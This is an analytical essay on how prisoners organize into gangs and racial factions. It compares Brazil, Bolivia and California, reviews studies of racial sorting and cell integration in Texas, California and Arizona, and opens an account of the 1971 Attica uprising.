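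Sex could matter for reasons other than numbers. Skarbek cites evidence against one such reason, that women are less violent. In Texas prisons, women took part in armed assaults at about the same rate as men and in unarmed fights at a higher rate. In England and Wales, women prisoners assaulted each other twice as often as men did. But women could still be less likely to build gangs. Men may be more likely to arrive with experience of street gangs, and they may trade more drugs on credit. Skarbek's comparison doesn't measure either.

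Long prison sentences don't explain the pattern well. Of the 2,644 women at Chowchilla, 923 were serving life. Gangs are powerful at the men's prisons Folsom and San Quentin, which both house prisoners from the state's two lowest security levels. Long sentences might even help a prison function without gangs, since people who will live together for 20 years have time to learn whom to trust.

### Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital

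In Brazil and Bolivia, where the state barely governs its prisons, prisoners built organizations that were not racial. At one Brazilian prison, five officers were in charge of 4,200 men.

San Pedro prison in Bolivia had about 1,500 prisoners in a space designed for 400, and guards did little except stop them from leaving. Prisoners bought their cells and held title deeds to them, and each of the eight housing sections elected representatives who settled disputes. A candidate had to own an unmortgaged cell and have no debts. Cells were worth more in well-run sections, so owners had a reason to want good government.

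The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Command of the Capital, Brazil's best-known prison organization, has a more violent history. In October 1992 prisoners rebelled at São Paulo's Carandiru prison, which held 7,000 men in space for 3,250, according to The Brazilian Report (2023). Armed police stormed the prison and killed 111 prisoners. In August 1993 eight prisoners founded the PCC at Taubaté, another prison in São Paulo state.

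Accounts differ on why the PCC was founded. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program describes the founders as men transferred from Carandiru who wanted to "combat oppression" in the state's prisons. Krimpedia's *PCC* quotes the journalist Josmar Jozino as saying that the founding statute mentions the Carandiru massacre. According to NDU Press (2019), the eight founders were the only prisoners at Taubaté from the state capital, and they made a pact to protect themselves from men from the interior who found them arrogant. They entered a prison football tournament with the letters PCC written on their shirts in ballpoint pen.

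Both accounts could be true. A group may start as protection against other prisoners and later find that a grievance against the state attracts far more recruits. Either way, the first division was between prisoners from the capital and those from the interior, and the PCC's political program gave it a reason to recruit outside both groups. InSight Crime notes that the PCC also adopted the slogan "peace, justice, freedom" from Comando Vermelho (Red Command), an older prison gang in Rio de Janeiro.

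As the PCC gained control, it set up courts to hear disputes and stopped prisoners from carrying knives. It had once enforced its orders with gruesome killings, but later used punishments of varying severity. Skarbek reports that prison homicides fell substantially after the PCC consolidated its power in 2006. He thinks a single ruling group has good reason to disarm everyone else, much as a state does.

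In May 2006 officials learned that the PCC planned to seize several prison units on Mother's Day and prepared to move 765 of its members to more secure prisons. PCC leaders responded with revolts inside and attacks outside. Prison Legal News' *200 Dead in Brazil Prison Uprisings, Street Violence* reports that prisoners took about 200 hostages on May 12 and that around 200 people died. PBS's *Brazil* (2008) reports more than 150 deaths over eight days, with 82 buses burned and 17 banks vandalized.

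No organization in California has matched this scale of joint action. The revolt fits Lessing's argument that strong gangs use mass violence to bargain with the state. But its immediate cause was a threat to the PCC's own leadership, and the hostages included prisoners' visiting relatives, so it is hard to treat the revolt simply as an expression of views all the prisoners shared.

The PCC also did not unite all of Brazil's prisoners. Its rivals include Família do Norte, a gang from the Amazon region, and Comando Vermelho, whose slogan it had borrowed. In January 2017, prisoners from Família do Norte killed dozens of men in a Manaus prison in an attack aimed at the PCC. A gang that rules alone may reduce violence inside its own prisons and still fight a gang that rules elsewhere. In Rio, according to the Small Arms Survey (2010), Comando Vermelho's dominance meant its rivals had to live in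 separate units.

Brazil's prisoners were racially mixed enough for racial gangs to have formed. In 2012 the probability that two randomly chosen prisoners differed by race was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for ethnicity in England and Wales. The absence of racial gangs makes more sense if one organization governs everyone in a prison, since a creditor then doesn't need to know which group is responsible for a stranger's debts. But this doesn't explain why São Paulo's prisoners ended up with one organization while California's ended up with several.

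*Self-governing prisons* (Butler, Slade and Dias, 2018) compares Kyrgyzstan, Northern Ireland and Brazil to test whether governance theory works outside the United States. It finds qualified support for the theory's account of why gangs emerge. But the theory explains little about how many gangs emerge or whether one becomes a monopoly, so the paper uses the older theories of importation and deprivation to explain those outcomes. Brazil shows why both were needed. The massacre was an extreme deprivation that prisoners of every color could blame on the state, while loyalty to a city was something prisoners brought in from outside.

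### Which conditions go with racial gangs

Readers can easily confuse two outcomes in these comparisons, whether prisoners organize under leaders at all and whether they do so by race. In the table, diversity is the probability that two prisoners belong to different racial or ethnic groups.

| Prisons | Number of prisoners | Diversity | How prisoners organize |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, men | Smallest prison 2,160 (2015) | 0.69 | Several racial gangs |
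| California, women | Largest prison 3,614 (2014) | 0.70 | Small, overlapping families |
| England and Wales | Average 710 (2015) | 0.43 | Mostly loose groups, with gangs in some prisons |
| Scandinavia | Averages of 68 to 88 | No figure | Informal sharing and shunning |
| San Pedro, Bolivia | About 1,500 | No figure | Elected housing sections |
| São Paulo, Brazil | 7,000 at Carandiru (1992) | 0.49 (all Brazil) | One dominant gang, not racial |

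Prisoners tend to organize under leaders where official control is weak and there are many prisoners. Chowchilla and the English high security prisons are exceptions. Racial organization appears only among California's men, so it correlates with everything that sets them apart. They live in large prisons within a large system, they are diverse, officials classify them by race, and they come from a country with a long history of segregation. Chowchilla's women share many of these conditions, which suggests that no single one is enough to produce racial organization, but the table can't show which combination is.

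Skarbek chose these cases because they differ widely in size and official control, which is a sensible way to test whether a theory is plausible. Comparing them can't establish cause, because there are more possible causes than cases. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion, since a researcher who started with Chowchilla and the English high security prisons would probably have given much less weight to population size.

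Comparing American states would avoid some of the differences between countries. Skarbek notes that California and Texas have more serious gang problems than Wyoming and Vermont, which have small prison systems. But Wyoming and Vermont are also much whiter, so a useful study would have to include small systems with racially diverse prisoners and large systems without that diversity.

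## Observation and interviews inside California prisons

California prisons officially sorted men by race, one of the conditions that distinguished them from prisons in England or Scandinavia. This made the men's confinement less uniform than it looked. In the 2000s, a man's race largely determined who could share his cell and whether he could leave it after a fight. Much of what outsiders know about this sorting comes from a few researchers who observed it and one who experienced it as a prisoner.

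### Sorting at intake

Twelve of California's 33 prisons had a reception center, where new arrivals usually spent up to 60 days while staff decided where to send them. For *It's Just Black, White, or Hispanic* (2008), the sociologist Philip Goodman spent about 60 hours at each of two such centers for men. He calls them Central, in a rural county north of Los Angeles, and South, near the city. Each held about 6,000 men, roughly twice its design capacity. He watched officers process several thousand men at Central and more than 1,000 at South.

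Goodman chose these sites for convenience and held no formal interviews. He took few notes because he thought open note-taking would alarm the people he was watching, but he sometimes wrote down bits of conversation in the bathroom. He reconstructed the dialogue in his article from memory, and he says the gist is accurate but the exact words may not be.

Officers filled out a housing form, number 1882, for every man they processed. It had a space for a single "ethnicity" and spaces for gangs and groups, with Skinhead, Crip and Blood printed as examples. An officer asked each man his race and then his gang or group. He could say he had no gang, but he had to name one race. At South, the choices were Black, white, Hispanic and Other, and a man who chose Other still had to say which of the main groups he would live with.

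One man at South told the officer that he was Portuguese. The officer asked if he meant white, and the man said no. He explained that he usually lived with "the Others", but the officer replied that at South it was just Black, white or Hispanic. The man said again that he was Portuguese. A second officer, who had been listening, suggested putting him with the Black prisoners. When the man objected, the second officer remarked that *now* he was serious, and the man agreed to live with the whites. The first officer wrote "White" on the form and left out "Portuguese".

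As Goodman reads it, the second officer was threatening to house the man with a group that might not accept him. The threat worked only because prisoners enforced these boundaries. The officer used the division among prisoners to get an answer that fitted the form, and that answer helped maintain the division.

Goodman calls the result a "negotiated settlement". Administrators designed the form, officers decided which answers to accept, and prisoners supplied most of the information because they arrived with very little paperwork. Prisoners sometimes got their way. More than a dozen men who looked white to the officers asked to live with the Southerners, a group officials defined as Hispanics from southern California. All of them succeeded, although some officers teased or swore at them. A few white men at South persuaded officers to house them with the Crips, a gang most people think of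 as Black. One officer explained that the white prisoners would surely beat such a man up.

Other requests failed. More than a dozen men at Central said they ran with the Christians, but most officers found this funny and nobody recorded it. A Filipino man at South had to choose another race to live with and picked Black prisoners, whereas at Central he could have lived with other Asians. The form didn't dictate this difference, so local staff must have decided how many races their prison would recognize. Race is an easy marker of group membership partly because officials had already sorted everyone into a few categories.

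The practice of giving men cellmates of their own race did not appear in any of the department's policy manuals. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. California* that courts must apply their strictest standard of review to this practice.

### Racial rules in a county jail

Michael Walker saw what happened after intake because he was a prisoner himself. New Books Network's *Michael L. Walker, "Indefinite"* reports that police arrested him, then a graduate student, when he tried to pay parking tickets. Between 2006 and 2008 he spent about 135 days in a Southern California county jail system, 120 of them in a row. Most of the men around him were waiting for their cases to finish.

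In *A Strange Democracy*, Walker describes the holding cell where men waited for a housing assignment. It was about six feet by eleven, with one toilet, and some men slept under the benches. Men of all races talked and shared food there. When Walker didn't want his milk, a Latino prisoner asked for it.

A deputy then called the men out one at a time and asked each about his gang, his tattoos and whether he got along with all races. In practice, the deputy looked at a man and assigned him a race. The jail sent each man to a housing unit where he belonged to one of three factions: the "blacks", the "southsiders" (Latinos and Native Americans) or the "woods" (whites). A unit never had more than a few Asians, so they had to pledge themselves to one of the three factions, usually the "blacks".

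Prisoners were now forbidden to share food with another faction, use its phone, shower or tables, or play games with its members. When Walker's group wanted two southsiders to join a basketball game, the southsider leader shook his head and walked away. Walker bought a drawing from a Latino prisoner for two packets of noodles, but they had to arrange the deal out of sight of the other southsiders.

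Each faction had a representative, and deputies dealt with its members through him. When a Black prisoner whispered a request to a deputy, the deputy replied loudly, "Who is your rep". Representatives read other men's written requests before staff saw them, carried hot water to the cells, and met with staff when a fight between factions seemed likely. This saved the deputies work, much as Roth and Skarbek's model of the warden would predict.

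Representatives also used force. Walker passed a cell where the white leader was beating a man who had stayed in his cell while the unit's common room was open. White prisoners had to come out so that their side would have enough men if a race riot broke out.

In a later article on the same fieldwork, *Race making in a penal institution* (2016), Walker argues that official sorting and everyday dealings among prisoners reinforced each other, and that together they increased violence within races and the potential for violence between them. His observations support the first claim about violence better than the second, because he saw several fights and beatings within factions but never experienced a conflict between them. He had no similar jail without factions for comparison, so he could not measure an increase in either. He also belonged to the Black faction and learned much of what he knew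 about the other two by watching them or hearing other people's stories.

### Where the rules relaxed

The same jail held occasional church services where men from every faction talked about their nightmares and their families and prayed hand in hand. Then they walked ten yards back to their unit and stopped speaking to one another. This is hard to explain by racial hatred alone, since their opinions of other races probably hadn't changed during the walk. The men were following rules that applied in the unit but not at the services.

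In the trustee pod, a unit for prisoners with jobs and release dates, the jail also put men of different races in the same cells. Walker reports no racial politics there, but these men had more to lose from a fight than men facing a murder trial. Dolovich, in *Two Models of Prison*, also found no gang politics in the Los Angeles jail's dorms for gay and transgender prisoners, though a similar caution applies to that finding.

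*Race in California's prison fire camps for men* (Goodman 2014) examines how physical space, prison politics and race are connected in everyday life at the camps, where prisoners live while they fight wildfires. It contrasts the camps with walled prisons and their electrified fences. The state has 35 camps with some 1,700 prisoners, or about 49 per camp, according to the magazine Inquest. Under governance theory, racial rules should be weak in places that small. But a man who might return to a walled prison has reason to keep some of its rules, since other prisoners could hold his conduct in camp against him.

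### Lockdowns by race

In 2006 a group of prisoners attacked two guards at High Desert State Prison. The warden locked the prison down and kept the African Americans in one wing in their cells for 14 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California prisons to end race-based policy for inmate violence* (2014). One of the men, Robert Mitchell, sued in 2008. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2013), which sided with the prisoners, quotes an official's testimony that nothing indicated Mitchell or 590 other Black prisoners were involved in the attack.

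The state said that after an incident involving any race, "all inmates of that race are locked up", which meant confining men who were not involved. Officers put color-coded signs outside cells to mark the race of the men inside. The Los Angeles Times' *California will end race-based punishment in state prisons* (2014) reports that the prisoners' lawyers cited as many as 160 race-based lockdowns of six weeks or longer in a single year. After a riot between northern and southern Mexican gangs at Pelican Bay State Prison, a lockdown lasted three years, and officials assigned jobs, housing and exercise times by race.

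Segregation in California's prison cells was unwritten, but the written rules also allowed different treatment by race. The department's operations manual let wardens single out a racial group when they judged it necessary.

Locking down prisoners by race gave each man a strong reason to control others of his own race and much less reason to care how the rest treated the guards. Suppose a wing holds 200 men, 50 from each of four racial groups, and one attacks a guard. If the warden locks down the whole wing, 199 other men lose their yard time, and each has a reason to restrain anyone else who might attack a guard, whatever his race. If the warden locks down only the attacker's race, 49 others lose yard time and the remaining 150 keep theirs.

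Keeping away from gangs didn't protect a prisoner from a lockdown by race, so he had some reason to want a leader who could keep men of his race in line. These lockdowns also made joint protest harder to organize. One would leave 50 men furious with the warden, while 150 others could still go outside and might lose that privilege if they joined them.

The state replied that gangs recruited by race and might order every man of their race to fight, member or not. An official argued that if wardens couldn't confine only one race, they would have to confine everyone in the area or risk more violence. Walker's experience gives this argument some support, because a Black representative told him that if fighting broke out with the southsiders in the next unit, their own unit would have to fight too.

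The U.S. Department of Justice answered that race alone was not evidence that a particular man would take part in violence. It proposed confining either the men officials suspected for reasons other than race or everyone in the area during an investigation. Both options would have kept violent men locked up, although the second would have confined more uninvolved men at first.

California gave up its policy of race-based lockdowns in 2014. Under the *Stipulated Settlement*, officials may lock down everyone in an affected area or use individual threat assessments, but they may not impose or lift a lockdown by race or ethnicity. The case was a class action on behalf of all male prisoners subject to the policy, so men of every race stood to gain. But it took lawyers to combine their complaints, and the suit could succeed without prisoners trusting men from other groups.

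### Shared grievances among separated prisoners

Prisoners who lived under these divisions held similar views of the authorities. Calavita and Jenness (2018), in *Race, Grievance Systems, and Prisoners' Perceptions of Justice in Three California Prisons*, interviewed a random sample of 120 men. Race made no statistically significant difference to how fairly the men said the justice system had treated them in the past, although researchers consistently find that Americans of different races view the system differently.

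Race also made no significant difference to their views of the grievance process, the formal procedure for complaining about anything from medical care to heat. Prisoners must finish it before they can go to court. Men of all races judged it mainly by whether they won, and UCI School of Social Ecology's *Getting justice while doing time* reports that staff deny 99 percent or more of grievances. Jenness describes the prison as "the defendant, judge and jury". She and Calavita suggest that imprisonment may "perversely level the attitudinal gap" between races.

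Prisoners in California shared a resentment of the authorities, and their official complaints almost always failed. Yet they remained racially separated, so shared resentment was not enough to unite them.

Grievances still matter. Calavita and Jenness recorded what each man thought, but a man may not know that prisoners at the next table think the same. Even if he does, he needs some assurance that they will act with him and not leave him to be punished alone. Rules against eating or exercising together make that assurance hard to get. The grievance process also handles complaints one man at a time, so hundreds of men can have the same complaint rejected without ever raising it together.

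A sample of 120 is also small for finding differences between races. Suppose 40 percent of Black prisoners and 60 percent of white prisoners in the three prisons thought the system had treated them fairly. If the sample included 40 men from each group, a standard significance test would miss that 20-point gap slightly more than half the time. Smaller groups are even harder to study. Officials put about 6 percent of the state's prisoners in the "Other" category, which would mean around seven men in a sample this size.

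Random samples can also miss the few people who start a protest. If one prisoner in 200 were ready to organize a protest, a sample of 120 would have a 55 percent chance of including none of them. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against a very large racial gap in these prisons than against a moderate one, and they provide little evidence about potential leaders.

### Do officials create the division or record it?

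Prisoners and officials tend to blame each other for racial separation. Pacific Standard's *The End to Race-Based Lockdowns in California Prisons* mentions a London academic whose interviewees said they were not racist when they arrived in prison, and that prison policies and officers' expectations led them to associate only with their own race. The corrections department has said it merely separates men who don't see themselves as compatible.

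Much of the evidence Goodman heard for the officials' view came from officials themselves. In a dormitory at Central he saw three metal boxes for haircut requests, labeled "Black Barber", "White Barber" and "Hispanic Barber". A lieutenant told him that prisoners refused clippers that had touched the hair of another race. Officers at one prison also said that white prisoners had started a riot because a white man was living with Black men. Both accounts may be true, but they also shift blame from staff to prisoners.

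A story that a prisoner told Walker is harder to dismiss. A white man called Big Mike had shared a cell with a Korean man for 14 months without incident. Then the white faction's representative complained to deputies that the arrangement "wasn't right", and the jail moved the Korean man out. Officials had allowed the mixed cell until a prisoner objected to it.

One of Goodman's interviews shows how hard the two influences can be to separate. A white newcomer at Central said that he didn't run with any group and would be fine with a Black cellmate. The officer started to record him as unaffiliated. When the man asked whether that was bad, the officer said it probably wasn't good, offered to put him with the whites and warned that they would ask him a lot of questions. The officer may have talked a willing man out of an integrated cell, but he may also have given a frightened newcomer accurate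 advice. Goodman is inclined to think the officer was teaching the man to see himself as one of the Whites, but Goodman later saw dozens of white men register as unaffiliated without trouble.

The men in Walker's holding cell shared food before classification and stopped afterwards. This doesn't establish that officials create the division, because the men also moved into units where factions already had leaders and rules. They would probably have met those leaders even if the deputy had never asked about race, although the factions might have found it harder to control who lived where without official sorting.

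Other California jails evidently didn't all handle race in the same way. *It Ain't Home Base No More* (Caudill, Trulson and colleagues, 2022) examines a county jail after realignment, California's 2011 shift of offenders from prisons to jails. Race came to play a larger role in relations among inmates, and their illicit economy grew. Men with prison experience may have brought its racial rules with them, or a bigger market may have made group guarantees more useful. Realignment can't have created racial politics in Walker's jail, though, because he left three years before it began. *Carceral logics*, a three-year study of a San Francisco jail where 60 to 70 percent of prisoners were Black, describes staff and prisoners working in a system that disavowed race in its daily operations.

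Fieldwork is strong enough to show that officials and prisoners both actively maintained racial divisions. Officials rejected some identities, merged others and punished uninvolved men by race. Prisoners beat men who ignored the racial rules and objected to mixed cells that staff had allowed. But Goodman and Walker observed institutions where both groups were enforcing separation, so neither could see how much would remain if officials stopped sorting by race.

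## Racial integration of prison cells as a test

If official sorting creates racial division in prison, the division should fade when officials stop sorting prisoners in the way Goodman observed. Lawsuits by prisoners have forced California and Arizona to change how they choose cellmates, as an earlier suit did in Texas. These changes are the closest thing to a field experiment on official segregation.

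### Johnson v. California

Garrison Johnson, who is Black, entered California's prison system in 1987. Each time he moved to a new prison, officials gave him a Black cellmate. He sued in 1995, at first without a lawyer, and the Supreme Court decided his case ten years later.

The opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, describe the reception centers' unwritten practice, which applied to new and transferred prisoners for up to 60 days. Officials assigned cellmates in two-man cells mainly by race, and the department admitted that a prisoner's chance of getting a cellmate of another race was close to zero. Officials also separated Japanese Americans from Chinese Americans. Jobs, meals and yards were officially integrated, and after the 60 days prisoners could usually choose their own cellmates.

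The state argued that it had to separate men by race until it knew who was dangerous, because prison gangs recruited by race and because staff couldn't see into a cell without walking up to it. An associate warden was certain that ignoring race would lead to fights in the cells and the yard. The state also called the practice neutral, since it separated every race equally.

The Court ruled 5–3 that judges must apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that prison security was a compelling interest but rejected the claim that the practice was neutral. She warned that segregating cellmates might "breed further hostility among prisoners". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the practice was constitutional.

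The dissenters disagreed with the majority for opposite reasons. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, would have deferred to prison officials on a brief measure meant to save lives. Justice Stevens would have struck the practice down at once. About 85 percent of the men it covered were transfers, whose records the state already had, so he thought officials could judge them individually. He also noted that the state hadn't cited any violent incident between cellmates of different races that had prompted the practice. However, a state that rarely mixes cellmates will have few such incidents to cite, which weakens this evidence.

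The two sides settled in December 2005. *Update on California Prison Crisis* (Bradlee, 2009) reports that California agreed to stop using race as the sole factor in housing, both in reception centers and in prisons.

### How Texas mixed its cells

Texas had already tried the cell integration that California feared. Allen Lamar, a prisoner, sued the state in 1972. In 1977 Texas agreed to integrate its two-man cells, but it then resisted doing so for 14 years. In *First Available Cell*, Trulson and Marquart describe a multiracial group of prisoners who sided with the prison system to keep cells segregated because they feared that mixed cells would bring racial violence.

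Before July 1991, Texas assigned cellmates by prisoners' preference. Prison Legal News' *Prison System Increases Cell Integration to Avoid Fines* reports that only about 2 percent of 11,000 double cells were racially mixed. Random pairing would have mixed nearly two thirds of them. Texas had a long history of official segregation, so these choices don't show what prisoners would have wanted without it. But they suggest that dropping an official racial rule changes little if prisoners can still pick their cellmates.

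Texas began integrating its cells on a large scale in late 1991, under threat of heavy fines. According to *The Caged Melting Pot* (Trulson and Marquart, 2002), a committee considered each man's health, criminal experience, gang ties and tendency to be violent or passive. He then went to the first suitable cell available, whatever the race of the man already in it. He couldn't ask for a particular cellmate. Officials could restrict him to cellmates of his own race if he belonged to a racial gang, had taken part in three racially motivated incidents in two years, or had a confirmed history of certain kinds of racial victimization outside prison. Violence alone wasn't supposed to qualify anyone for a same-race cell.

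Trulson and Marquart compared recorded assaults between cellmates in mixed and same-race cells. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Year | Share of double cells that were mixed | Assaults per 1,000 men in mixed cells | Assaults per 1,000 men in same-race cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 27% | 21 | 15 |
| 1992 | 44% | 23 | 19 |
| 1993 | 53% | 15 | 17 |
| 1994 | 56% | 13 | 13 |
| 1995 | 57% | 16 | 18 |
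| 1996 | 59% | 17 | 19 |
| 1997 | 60% | 17 | 19 |
| 1998 | 63% | 17 | 20 |
| 1999 | 62% | 18 | 21 |

The researchers write that mixed cells had the higher rate only in 1992, but their own counts show a higher rate in mixed cells in 1991 too. The 1991 figures are unreliable because large-scale integration began so late that year. They blame the violence of 1992 mainly on a new classification system that Texas had rushed into use.

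After that, mixed cells were usually a little safer. In 1999 officials recorded one assault for every 28 mixed cells and one for every 24 same-race cells. Over the decade, they judged race to be the motive in 10 percent of assaults between cellmates of different races.

### Screening and what the rates can prove

The men in same-race cells included everyone whom officials had restricted to cellmates of his own race, such as confirmed members of racial gangs. These restricted men may have been more likely to attack any cellmate, which would make same-race cells look more dangerous even if mixing had no effect.

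Trulson and Marquart reply that very few men had such restrictions, and the 1999 figures support this claim. The prison population that year was 44 percent Black, 30 percent white and 26 percent Hispanic. Pairing these men at random would have mixed about 65 percent of cells, and Texas reached 62 percent. If everyone else was paired at random, only about 1,000 cells, or 2,000 men, could have been restricted by race.

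But even 2,000 men could account for the whole gap in 1999 if they assaulted their cellmates at nearly three times the rate found in mixed cells. Trulson and Marquart had no data on individual prisoners, so they couldn't check this. They also concede that they have no solid evidence on whether officials integrated only the "best risks".

Texas also kept its most persistently violent prisoners in single cells, which removed them from both sides of the comparison. The state had room to do this. Marquart told News21's *Integrating California's Prison Cells* (2010) that Texas had added about 60 prisons in the 1980s and 1990s and that he doubted overcrowded California could integrate without building more.

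The study is weak evidence that racial integration makes cellmates safer. It is much stronger evidence against the prediction that it would cause a bloodbath, since nearly 30,000 Texas prisoners had a cellmate of another race in 1999. It therefore supports Stevens's argument for judging men individually, but not the idea that a prison can safely ignore gang ties.

Trulson and Marquart present their results as support for the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's proposal that contact reduces prejudice when people have equal status, shared goals and the support of the authorities. But their study measured assaults, not prejudice. They argue that a shared cell makes men roughly equal, though they admit in a footnote that one cellmate often dominates the other.

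Governance theory could also explain these rates. If groups are held responsible for their members, a fight between men of different races can involve two groups, while a fight between men of the same race stays within one. Leaders would then have more reason to prevent fights in mixed cells. Fewer assaults in those cells could mean either that cellmates had become friends or that gangs were firmly in control.

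### California after the settlement

California borrowed much of the Texas method but applied it slowly. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *In-Cell Racial Integration Plan* (2007) called for systemwide integration starting in March 2008. The program instead began with pilots, and the one at the Sierra Conservation Center produced two very different results.

Bradlee reports that integration went smoothly in Sierra's two-man cells, which were in a unit for men who had asked to live apart from the general population. A former skinhead there called his Latino cellmate one of the best he had ever had.

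In Sierra's lower-security dormitories, 36 men shared a room built for 16. Men of different races already slept in neighboring beds, but an unwritten rule forbade them to share a bunk bed. When officials announced that they would integrate the bunks, 1,800 prisoners refused to work or eat in the dining hall for three days. One white protester said he feared that another white prisoner would punish him for letting a man of another race sleep in his bunk, and that he wasn't worried about Black or Latino gangs.

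Bradlee suggests that men in two-man cells were less exposed to such pressure, whereas a man in a dormitory had at least thirty others around him. That is plausible, but the men in the cells also stood to lose their protected housing if they broke the rules. The pilot can't separate these two explanations.

After the protest, about half of the men arriving in the dormitories refused to integrate. Officials wrote them up for breaking the rules and then housed them with their own race, so men who refused got the housing their faction demanded. Rudy Luna, an assistant to the warden at San Quentin, had hoped that integration would give reluctant gang members an "excuse" to live with other races. Letting men refuse undercut that excuse, which works only if other prisoners believe the man had no choice.

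In *It'll Never Happen*, Lindsey (2009) tested whether information from the state's revised intake form predicted which men were willing to integrate. Race was not a significant predictor, although prisoners and officers had expected it to be. Older men and men with safety concerns were more willing, and gang members were less so. These results fit the idea that group discipline matters more than racial feeling. However, Lindsey worked for the corrections department and had no data on what happened once men shared cells. Men may also have told officials what the officials wanted to hear, since refusing an assignment could bring punishment.

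By August 2010 the program had reached four of the state's 30 men's prisons. Five months after integration began at Folsom, News21 found that racial groups still held their own parts of the yard. More than a dozen prisoners said nothing had changed. Michael Parks, a Black prisoner who had lived only with Black men at Folsom, said he had no say over his cellmate when he served time in Texas: "whatever race the guy is, you learn to live with him".

 

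The department told News21 that it wasn't counting racially mixed cells and wouldn't measure success that way. In one wing at Mule Creek, a prison for men who needed protection, a board on the wall showed that 31 of 100 cells were mixed. The department said that integration had caused no racial violence, but a Folsom spokesman acknowledged that rumors about the program had raised tensions before a disturbance there that prisoners called a riot.

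*Integrated Housing*, from the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's manual, still says that race may not be a primary factor in housing and that men who refuse a suitable mixed cell face discipline. It also tells staff not to delay filling a bed just to create a mixed cell. *The Classroom and the Yard* (Sadin, Lerman and Fils, 2025) describes California's prisons as still deeply divided, but its evidence on cell assignments dates from 2008 and 2009.

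### Arizona's rewards for mixing

A Black prisoner in Tucson, Arizona, sued in 2013 over racial segregation in prison housing. According to KSL, he complained that officials housed him with another Black man, who pressured him to join a gang. Housing prisoners with cellmates of their own race may protect them from other groups, but it can also expose them to gang recruitment within their own group.

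Clarke reports in *Stipulated Order Desegregates Arizona Prisons; $195,000 in Attorney Fees Awarded* that a judge approved an order on February 5, 2016, to desegregate housing and jobs in Arizona prisons. The state said that its dormitories, which held about 85 percent of its beds, were already integrated, and that suddenly mixing two-man cells could be deadly. It planned to finish by 2021. Yet the Arizona Department of Corrections, Rehabilitation and Reentry's *Integrated Housing Program* (2024) applies only to prisons that have implemented the program, which suggests that some still hadn't.

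Arizona relies on rewards more than punishment. A man on the lowest level of privileges can move up a level by agreeing to live with someone of another race. If he refuses without a valid reason, he stays on the lowest level and has to take courses called "Living with Others" and "Tolerating Differences", but officials may not discipline him for refusing.

*Carceral racialization, prison segregation, and the Integrated Housing Program in Arizona* (2024) reports that prisoners coordinate to get around the program and avoid full integration, and that they use race to organize prison life in a way that differs from racial identity outside. The paper draws on interviews with prisoners and on its authors' own experience as gang-affiliated inmates. This evidence can show how prisoners resist the policy, but not how many cells remain segregated as a result.

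Rewards may work poorly against this kind of resistance because a man who accepts better privileges has visibly chosen them over his group's rules. A man in Texas could say that the state had given him no choice.

### Changes outside the cell

Some evidence from Texas suggests that racial conflict decreased outside shared cells. Excluding assaults between cellmates of different races, officials recorded 301 racially motivated incidents in 1991 and 62 in 1999, while the prison population grew from about 47,000 to 126,000. Integration may have helped, but Texas was also opening new prisons and isolating more of its violent prisoners. The counts also depend on how officers judged motives.

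Gangs persisted in Texas after integration, and Skarbek still lists it among the states with serious gang problems. Trulson and Marquart raise the possibility that forced integration turned prisoners against the staff. They describe an "us against them" mentality and some evidence that violence shifted from other prisoners to officers around the time desegregation began. But they doubt that desegregation was the only cause, and assaults on officers don't show that men of different races planned anything together.

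The clearest joint actions in these cases defended separation. Prisoners of several races supported segregation in the Texas lawsuit, and 1,800 men at Sierra stopped work over racially mixed bunks. Prisoners can cooperate on a large scale without giving up their racial groups, and may even cooperate to preserve them.

Sadin and colleagues argue that prison college classes can meet Allport's conditions for contact to reduce prejudice, while ordinary prison life violates all of them. They surveyed 323 men in a prison college and interviewed 27 former students. Men who had taken more classes reported better racial attitudes and more diverse social networks. But the men chose whether to enroll and stay, so those who were already more open to other races may have taken more classes.

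California may eventually have fewer prisoners sharing cells. Its prisons now hold fewer than 90,000 people, about half as many as in 2006, and the Los Angeles Times reports that some policymakers and prison officials want more single cells. Single cells would protect men from violent cellmates of any race, but would also end the forced contact that Texas used to integrate its prisoners.

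## The Attica uprising of 1971

Prisoners at Attica, a maximum security prison in rural western New York, already had single cells when they revolted on September 9, 1971. Almost 1,300 men, most of them Black but several hundred white or Puerto Rican, occupied an exercise yard with more than 40 hostages. Four days later, state police retook the prison with gunfire. Forty-three people died in all. Attica has become the standard American example of prisoners uniting across race, but some of the men in the yard may not have wanted to be there.

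Much of the evidence comes from the New York State Special Commission on Attica (1972), usually called the McKay Commission after its chairman, the law school dean Robert McKay. The commission interviewed about 1,600 of the men who were imprisoned at Attica that September and about 400 of their guards. But nearly all of the roughly 80 prisoners whom officials suspected of leading the uprising or committing crimes during it refused to talk because they feared prosecution.

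### Equal rules, unequal jobs

Attica held 2,243 men, of whom 54 percent were Black, 37 percent white and 9 percent Puerto Rican. More than three quarters came from cities. None of the 398 uniformed officers was Black, one was Puerto Rican, and most came from the countryside.

Prisoners of every race spent 14 to 16 hours a day alone in their cells, and most could shower only once a week. The state gave each man one roll of toilet paper a month and no toothpaste. He had to buy anything else he needed with wages that averaged about $7.50 a month.

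Many accounts add overcrowding to this list and say that Attica was built for about 1,200 men. That figure is hard to reconcile with the McKay Commission's description of four main blocks that each held about 500 men in single cells and a fifth block, added in 1966, with room for 200. The workshops were certainly crowded, since officials assigned 450 men to metal shops that had work for 250.

Jobs were where treatment differed most clearly by race. The commission's figures give these shares of white prisoners:

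| Assignment | Share white |
|---|---|
| All prisoners | 37% |
| Powerhouse | 74% |
| Messengers | 70% |
| Clerks | 67% |
| Officers' dining hall | 62% |
| Metal shops | 24% |
| Grading companies (menial outdoor work) | 20% |

Prisoners wanted the first four of these jobs and disliked the last two. The deputy superintendent, Leon Vincent, said he had ended discrimination with a quota system and that few Black men could type or keep books. But serving food to the officers didn't require those skills. About 200 Black and Spanish-speaking prisoners had finished high school, and no job at Attica required more education than that. There were exceptions, such as the laundry, a desirable assignment where 66 percent of the workers were Black.

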